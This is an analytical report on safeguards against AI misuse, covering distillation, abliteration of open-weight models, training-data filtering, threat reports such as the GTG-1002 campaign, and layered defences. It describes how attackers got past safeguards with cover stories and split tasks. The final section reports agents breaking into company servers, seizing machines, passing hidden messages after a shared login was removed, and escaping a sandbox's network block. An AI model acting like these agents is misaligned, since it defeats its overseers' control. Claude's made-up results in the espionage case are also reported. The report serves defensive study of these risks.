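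Distilling a model gives the copier less than stealing its weights would. The new model learns only from the answers it receives, so it may miss abilities that the questions didn't draw out. CBS News reports that Moonshot itself says Kimi K3 trails the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Output filters help because blocked answers can't become training data. But the filters let through answers that teach general programming and reasoning skills, and the company that trains the new model decides which safeguards it has. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, so people can run it without a filter and use any abilities it copied.

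The number of tokens doesn't show how much a model gained from the copied answers, because the same tokens could make a large difference to one model and almost none to another. Moonshot and DeepSeek also have skilled researchers and other sources of data. Estimating the effect would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the copied answers and one without.

The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts that behave unlike a person, for example by running nonstop or reaching their usage limit soon after being opened. They also suggest making answers less useful to suspected copiers by limiting how much reasoning the model shows, varying its style, or quietly sending requests to a weaker model.

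Quiet measures are harder than a ban for a copier to detect and work around, but also for an innocent customer to challenge. A software company that runs automated tests all night could look much like a distillation campaign. If the developer wrongly flags it, the company may keep paying for a strong model while receiving answers from a weak one, with no refusal message to alert it. Developers should therefore reserve such measures for accounts with several independent signs of copying, and measure how often they flag legitimate customers.

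## What protects a model whose weights are public?

Some developers publish their weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Weight security and egress limits then have nothing to protect, and most other safeguards stop working too. Anyone who downloads the model can run it where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply, as a thief could with a stolen copy. The developer could include a filter with the download, but users could delete it or never turn it on. A company that hosts the model can filter its own service, but customers who don't want a filter can go elsewhere.

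The developer also can't fix or withdraw downloaded copies, so people can keep using the old version for as long as they like.

Refusal training stays with the model because it is part of the weights, but users can remove it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. After abliteration, which removes safety constraints, it refused only 6% of them. Many users don't have to do this themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face, and that hundreds of these versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, appeared after its release.

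The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has, which makes them hard to run privately. This obstacle may not last long for any given ability. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research organization Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. People can also rent computing power cheaply. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cost of one long simulated cyber attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

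### How far behind are open-weight models?

The missing safeguards matter less if open-weight models are much weaker than the guarded ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It measured ability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

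This test is generous because an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. If it had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. The average gap in ability was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The real lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because developers tune these models to public tests, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because they run open-weight models through outside providers that reduce the models' quality.

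For cyber attacks, AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The best-known simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table includes a later estimate from Epoch's separate cyber index:

| Source and date | Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
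| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. Epoch's October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

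An open-weight model can also be much closer to the leading models in one dangerous skill than it is on average. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, while Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model best known for its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. In April 2026, AISI had called the preview version of Mythos one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Anthropic has a commercial reason to make open-weight competitors look dangerous, but Tom's Hardware reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion in September.

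The results for Kimi K3 in July had been more reassuring. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. It completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, cited the exploit results as a sign that alarm over open-weight models might be exaggerated. The later tests of GLM-5.3 weaken that argument considerably.

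### What a few months are worth

The lag limits the "adaptation buffer" described earlier. If the lag is six months, even a perfect filter on a hosted model keeps a given ability from attackers for only about six months.

Defenders of filters can reply that the newest abilities matter most. At any moment, the best closed models can do some things that no open-weight model can, and filters guard against misuse of those abilities, even as new ones replace them.

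The reply is strongest for software flaws. If defenders are first to use a new model to find and repair flaws that nobody else knows about, an open-weight model that gains the same skill six months later will find fewer to exploit. But the repairs have to reach users within those six months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

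Stronger filters on new closed models help less when an attacker needs only a certain amount of help. Someone trying to grow a known pathogen, for example, doesn't need the newest model, just one that is good enough. Once an open-weight model is good enough, the attacker can use it regardless of the filters on later closed models.

Open-weight models help defenders too. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on Claude models misclassified its work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this argument overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight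 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can give an open-weight model some lasting protection by removing dangerous material from its training data. Users who remove the model's refusals still can't extract knowledge it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using knowledge related to biological weapons.

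The researchers screened the training data in two stages, much like the cascades that check requests to hosted models. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, producing a list of about 6,000 terms according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work. About 92% of the main training data passed without further checks because the documents contained fewer than two of these terms. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, that could tell ordinary biology from the material the researchers wanted to remove.

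The whole process covered more than 400 million documents and took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics chips. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data for comparison. They preferred to remove too much data rather than too little. Their strong filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase to restore documents it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase to about 5%.

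O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A program that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, while random guessing would score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The filtered models also showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

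#### What happened when they tried to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues next retrained the models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining much better than models with other safeguards, which usually fail within several hundred steps.

The computing for this attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, too little to deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain than the computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need text that is more dangerous and harder to find. But only one person has to collect it, because that person can publish the retrained model for others to use.

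The main limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool could find such text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model might add little. That is reasonable for looking up a fact, but a more capable model could combine and explain material from many papers that the person couldn't understand alone.

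Their models were also far weaker than current ones. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they never taught the models to hold conversations or use tools. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science, a possibility these experiments couldn't test.

### Does data filtering make a model worse at science?

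Anthropic ran a similar experiment with information about CBRN weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful text and trained new models on the rest. They report that this reduced harmful ability by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

According to a summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. If random guessing scores 25%, the model went from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, which would account for the 33% reduction. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on general knowledge, code or prose. The unfiltered model already scored low on the harmful subjects, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on a model with expert knowledge.

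Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, since a long biology paper may contain only one dangerous passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the abilities the developer wanted to keep. Filtering was also more effective in larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model was about as weak in the removed subject as an unfiltered one trained with 7,000 times less computing. However, according to the study, larger models may relearn a subject from a few examples or from text in the prompt.

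These results don't rule out that filtering makes the model less useful to working biologists. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the removed material. A virologist would probably notice the missing knowledge immediately. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the removed text. The filtered model can learn from text in its prompt, so this would restore the missing knowledge for verified users only. It wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because users can attach any database they like.

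Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered the data for gpt-oss, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In the same article, Stella Biderman, a coauthor of *Deep Ignorance*, complains that companies disclose very little about such work. Without knowing what OpenAI removed, outsiders can't tell how much the filtering contributed to the model's safety.

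Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also retrained it to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan and colleagues object that, by this standard, each release raises the level of danger that the next one can match. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

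### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Other methods try to suppress dangerous knowledge in a model that has already learned it. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to process harmful text differently while leaving its response to harmless text alone. In simplified form, training minimizes

loss = *a* × ‖*r*(*x*) − *r*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)‖ + *b* × max(0, cos(*r*(*h*), *r*<sub>0</sub>(*h*)))

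Here *x* is harmless text, *h* is harmful text, and *r*<sub>0</sub> and *r* are the lists of activations in the original and new models. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between the two terms. The first term penalizes any change in activations on harmless text. The second uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations on harmful text. It reaches zero when they are at right angles, meaning the new activations no longer resemble the old ones.

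Developers can combine this with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted behavior, so that the model learns to resist it. A related method, called TAR, trains the model against simulated retraining. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test TAR because it is expensive and earlier studies had found that it often failed and damaged the model's writing.

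Circuit breaking worked about as well as data filtering when attackers could only send prompts. But it failed quickly under retraining, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, so a company that adapts such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident. After the same retraining, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. Methods applied after training probably hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little retraining brings it back.

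Circuit breaking helps where data filtering is weakest, which is when the prompt contains the answer. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even then, but no model withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplying the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on deliberately false biology, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

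Developers of open-weight models released in 2026 show little sign of having adopted effective methods of this kind. GLM-5.3 lost nearly all its refusals, and Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without any tampering. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times.

### Can data filtering work for cyber attacks?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus spreads. It seems to work much less well for general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models sometimes resisted jailbreaks less well than models trained on unfiltered data.

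Cyber skill depends on facts too, but most of it is a general ability that models learn from ordinary code. A developer could remove malware and descriptions of known exploits from the training data, but finding a new flaw requires understanding how programs handle memory, check permissions and respond to unexpected input. A good programming assistant needs the same understanding, so removing it would ruin the product.

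GLM-5.3 adds to these doubts. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI's statement that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training after the main phase. Z.AI presented it as a coding model with "emergent" cyber capabilities. This shows that a large gain in cyber skill is possible without new data in the main phase, though it doesn't show what would have happened if Z.AI had filtered the base model's data. Leaving security exercises out of post-training might not help much if the skill comes from practice at coding.

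Agents can also make up for facts missing from their training data by reading source code and documentation as they work. In Epoch's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 started from published fixes, which filtering its training data could not have kept from it.

A developer can delay publishing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. While a model is available only through the developer's own service, filters and account bans still work, and defenders can use it to look for flaws before attackers get an unrestricted copy. But if another company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, delaying further has no benefit.

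## Has misuse in the world fallen because of these safeguards?

Nobody knows. Developers have published many test results and a growing number of reports on attackers they have caught, but very little evidence of how much harm their safeguards have prevented.

### Why avoided harm is hard to observe

A test score shows how well a filter performs on a set of texts or against a group of testers. A list of banned accounts shows that real attackers used a model and that the developer noticed some of them. To measure avoided harm, a researcher would have to compare the attacks that happened with those that would have happened without the safeguard, and nobody can observe the second group.

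Without a control group like the one in a drug trial, it is hard to tell whether these safeguards have reduced misuse. A developer can't responsibly switch off its biological weapons filter for a random half of its customers, and biological attacks are so rare that the comparison would probably show no effect anyway. Cybercrime is common enough to count, but models, attackers and defenses all change from year to year, so a rise or fall can have many causes.

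Attackers who switch to another model also distort the figures, because the first developer records less misuse even though the victims are no better off. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of groups that seemed to use several models, and a probable Russian influence operation that had returned after earlier action against it.

Nearly all the figures come from the companies that built the safeguards. These companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check the logs. A rise in bans may mean more misuse, better detection or more customers.

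### How account monitoring works

Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* describes how its investigators follow up on suspicious accounts after filtering. Leads come from automated detection, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. The investigators review what the user did, try to identify who is behind the account, ban it, and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

Since most single flags are false, investigators look for patterns. Anthropic uses software that summarizes large numbers of conversations, which can expose a scheme that no single message reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes one such scheme. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked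 with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payment scheme.

Another case shows a benefit and a limit of monitoring. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some of these scientists had links to military institutions. The platform hid its content by using a service for which Anthropic doesn't keep customers' data.

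Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and the authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer also changed it so that biology prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and the research continued. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. But although the filter and the investigation both worked here, they apparently had little effect on the research.

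Companies try to limit such moves by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed further warning signs to other companies and the authorities.

Bans also work better against a whole organization than against one account at a time. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba's distillation campaign, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind such accounts and can require users it suspects to prove their identity.

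### What the threat reports count

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from its models. The 2026 cases are similar. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. According to Anthropic, Google published a tracker of hostile distillation in 2026.

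Anthropic has published the most detailed count. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 for the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential damage. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

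About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, but these accounts scored about ten points above the average.

This rise doesn't show that safeguards are failing. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyze. A filter that succeeds in discouraging amateurs early could also produce such a rise, because the remaining attackers would be fewer but more dangerous on average.

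Many bans also stop operations that were achieving little. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic found little sign that real people paid attention to most of them. Counting every article as avoided harm would greatly exaggerate the ban's benefit.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying operation that had got past its safeguards. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

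The attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no copy had information about the wider attack.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

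Anthropic's systems detected the campaign in mid-September because of its volume of activity. At the peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, several per second. The company spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations, though banning an account doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside a victim's network. Its report doesn't give a starting date, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers went unnoticed, but they had enough time to steal data and seem to have passed their access to other teams.

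Outside experts argued mainly about how independently Claude had worked. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa doubted the 90% figure and said existing scripts and frameworks could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, found many details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but thought an AI coordinating them was new. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* adds that some researchers suspected Anthropic's claims were a marketing tactic.

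Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

What the group could have done without Claude matters more for judging safeguards than the percentage does, but the published facts don't establish it. If Mitrokotsa is right, even a perfect filter would have prevented little, but a better filter could have prevented a lot if Claude replaced a team of experienced hackers, as Anthropic suggests.

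Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100. It stood out because its software had Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. Counting its attack techniques would not have distinguished it, because it used only 30 and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many.

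### The main cyber cases of 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working, including people acting alone:

| Group | Targets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stole mail and over 300,000 national identity records. AI agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
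| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Software, energy and airline companies, among others | Took over a terabyte of data from one company and the data of about 200 customers from another |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | About 50 organizations | Broke into several of them, and found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Stole access keys from one AI vendor, but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |
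| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets and other organizations | Got into at least 14 of them and published personal data |

Several of these attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to Anthropic. GTG-50029 used stolen keys to run its campaign for a month. Stolen keys weaken account monitoring because the attacker's requests appear under an honest customer's name, mixed with that customer's own.

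Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that these attackers used. This is the closest the threat reports come to a comparison group, but it's a poor one because attackers chose their own models, the public can't use Mythos, and the older models were evidently capable enough for many crimes. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

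There is better evidence that strong filters change what attackers do. According to Anthropic, Z.AI (called Zhipu in the report) tried to collect Fable's answers on cyber tasks to train its own model, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

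Similarly, a researcher who was planning to adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis. In such cases the filter leaves the project with a weaker assistant but doesn't stop it. How much this reduces the risk depends on how much more the stronger model would have helped.

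### The most a filter can prevent

A filter can't prevent harm that people would cause without the model. The upper limit on its benefit is therefore the model's uplift:

most harm a filter can prevent = harm with an unguarded model − harm without the model

If an unguarded model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *R*, then a perfect filter can prevent at most this share of the successes that would occur with the unguarded model:

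1 − 1/*R*

If a model doubles the chance of success, *R* is 2. A perfect filter could then prevent half the successes, since the other half would happen without the model.

The largest public laboratory trial of this kind of uplift gives an idea of *R* for biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

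The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed it, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that is far from statistically significant. The group with language models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step.

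So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that language models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

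By the formula above, a perfect filter could then prevent about 30% of successes on such a task. The share is 62% at the top of the interval and zero at the bottom, where the model makes people less successful. These shares assume that the same number of people try with or without the model, but a model that makes a project look feasible could lead more people to attempt it.

The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial is suitable for estimating what an unfiltered model adds but doesn't test a filter. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

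Results from mid-2025 may not hold for the models of late 2026. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and newer specialized systems make such errors less often. Many participants also made limited use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

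Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4, which participants could use, was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. The 1.42 estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much today's filters could prevent, though Anthropic's statement doesn't show that a novice would now succeed.

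### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to include red-teaming results in one. The developer first estimates the existing risk, using the time an attack takes without the model and the number of people willing to spend that long. The developer then estimates the risk with an unguarded model and uses the red-teaming results to estimate how much the safeguards reduce it. Subtracting the existing risk from the remaining risk gives the risk that the guarded model adds.

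Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that the number of people who persist with an attack each year is 20,000 divided by the hours it takes, and that each of them has a 5% chance of success:

| Situation | Hours needed | People who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2,000 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Unguarded model | 500 | 40 | 2.00 |
| Guarded model, 300 hours to get past the safeguards | 800 | 25 | 1.25 |
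| Guarded model, 7 hours to get past the safeguards | 507 | 39 | 1.97 |

The unguarded model adds 1.5 successes a year. Safeguards that take an attacker 300 hours to bypass halve this to 0.75. Safeguards that take only seven hours, the time an expert needed in the UK AI Security Institute's test, remove about 2% of the added successes. Novices would need longer, so the developer has to estimate the hours for the attackers it is worried about.

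The benefit also depends on the alternatives. If an open-weight model let people carry out the same attack in 600 hours, nobody would spend 800 hours on the guarded model. About 33 people would persist with the open-weight model, with 1.67 expected successes. The same safeguards would then prevent 0.33 successes a year instead of 0.75, although they would be just as hard to break.

The least certain input is how many people give up as an attack takes longer. Red-teaming can't measure this, because testers are paid to continue. If all 40 people in the example were determined enough to spend 800 hours, the safeguards would delay them without stopping any. Shah and colleagues pointed out that this link between difficulty and overall risk is missing. A safety case doesn't supply it, but the developer has to state a number that others can challenge.

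### Do the layers multiply?

Developers often argue that several imperfect safeguards are strong together. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, the calculation seems simple:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through only one attack in 1,000 if they failed independently. That requires the second layer to miss just 10% of the attacks that got past the first, and the third to miss just 10% of those that got past both.

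Suppose instead that 5% of attacks use a disguise that fools all three layers, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall, which means that it misses about 5.3% of the undisguised attacks. The share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.05

or 5%, fifty times the first estimate. Even if the disguise works in only 1% of attacks, about 1.1% get through, eleven times the first estimate. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss 10%.

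In practice, layers of safeguards are likely to share failures. Filters trained on similar examples tend to have similar gaps, and attackers look for prompts that get past every layer at once. A stolen API key can defeat both an identity check and a review of the account's history, because both then examine the honest customer instead of the thief. Layers that use different kinds of information should have fewer failures in common. GTG-1002 got past the safeguards that judged content by using a cover story and small tasks, but neither hid its thousands of requests.

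Developers can check whether layers of safeguards miss the same attacks by running those attacks against each layer alone and then against all of them together. The Frontier Model Forum describes both kinds of test as current practice. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks but together miss 2%, the developer should use the 2% in its safety case, not the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the separate rates. An attacker who adapts to the defenses may still get more than 2% of attacks through.

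## Do these safeguards also restrain AI agents that exceed their instructions?

Developers designed most of these safeguards to stop people with bad intentions, but an agent can also do harm while carrying out a request that no filter would block. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on linked files, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. After a long search for another way to finish, it tried to break into one of OpenAI's servers to get the files. OpenAI also describes a training task in which an agent had to set a post on a test website to a particular time. The website had no function for this, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time there.

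Neither request contained anything for an input filter to flag. To cover agents too, the same low-cost safeguards have to check or limit what an agent does.

### Which safeguards carry over?

| Safeguard | Use against a malicious user | Use against an agent that oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocks harmful requests | Little, if the request is harmless |
| Output filter | Stops harmful answers | Some, if it also reads the agent's commands |
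| Refusal training | Makes the model decline harmful requests | Uncertain, since staying within a task is a different skill |
| Verified access and account bans | Keep out suspicious users | Little, since the agent may work for an honest customer or the developer |
| Checks on actions | Can stop an attack that a user runs through an agent | Can stop a dangerous command whatever the request was |
| Network limits and narrow permissions | Limit what a misused agent can reach | The same |
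| Weight security | Hinders thieves | Hinders an agent that has gained access inside the company |

Refusal training seems to carry over poorly to agents that exceed their instructions. GPT-6 Astra refuses far more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found that in simulations Astra attacks the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Refusal tests measure how a model responds to a harmful request, while these simulations measure what it does to complete an assigned task.

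Network limits also help restrain these agents if they control where data can go, not only how fast. A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a huge file of weights, but an agent may need to send only a few lines of text to attack another company's server. In July, one of OpenAI's agents downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes through an OpenAI server. A cap on outgoing data would hardly have slowed this, because the file was coming in. A short list of approved destinations is more useful against such agents.

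Narrow permissions cost little, but agents may find a way around them. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for an internal server that supplies software packages, and the agents used it to leave each other messages. OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, but within days agents were leaving messages in the names of folders on the same server.

Weight security matters because an agent can get an insider's access. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of part of the company's research computing and obtained credentials for the service that stores its secrets. OpenAI later moved the weights of the research models involved to restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys.

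### The state of the safeguards in each incident

In the main incidents of 2026, testers had switched off the cyber filters to measure how well a model could carry out attacks that the filters would otherwise block. The incidents show how much depends on the remaining safeguards, but they provide no evidence of how well the filters work when they are on.

| Incident | Cyber filters | Internet access | Also missing |
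|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Off | Blocked, but agents got around the block | The standing instructions and command reviews used in OpenAI's products |
| AISI's cyber test | Off | Open on purpose | Monitoring built to watch the test as it ran |
| Anthropic's models at an outside tester | Off | Open by mistake | An accurate description of the test |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

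OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents in the test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package server.

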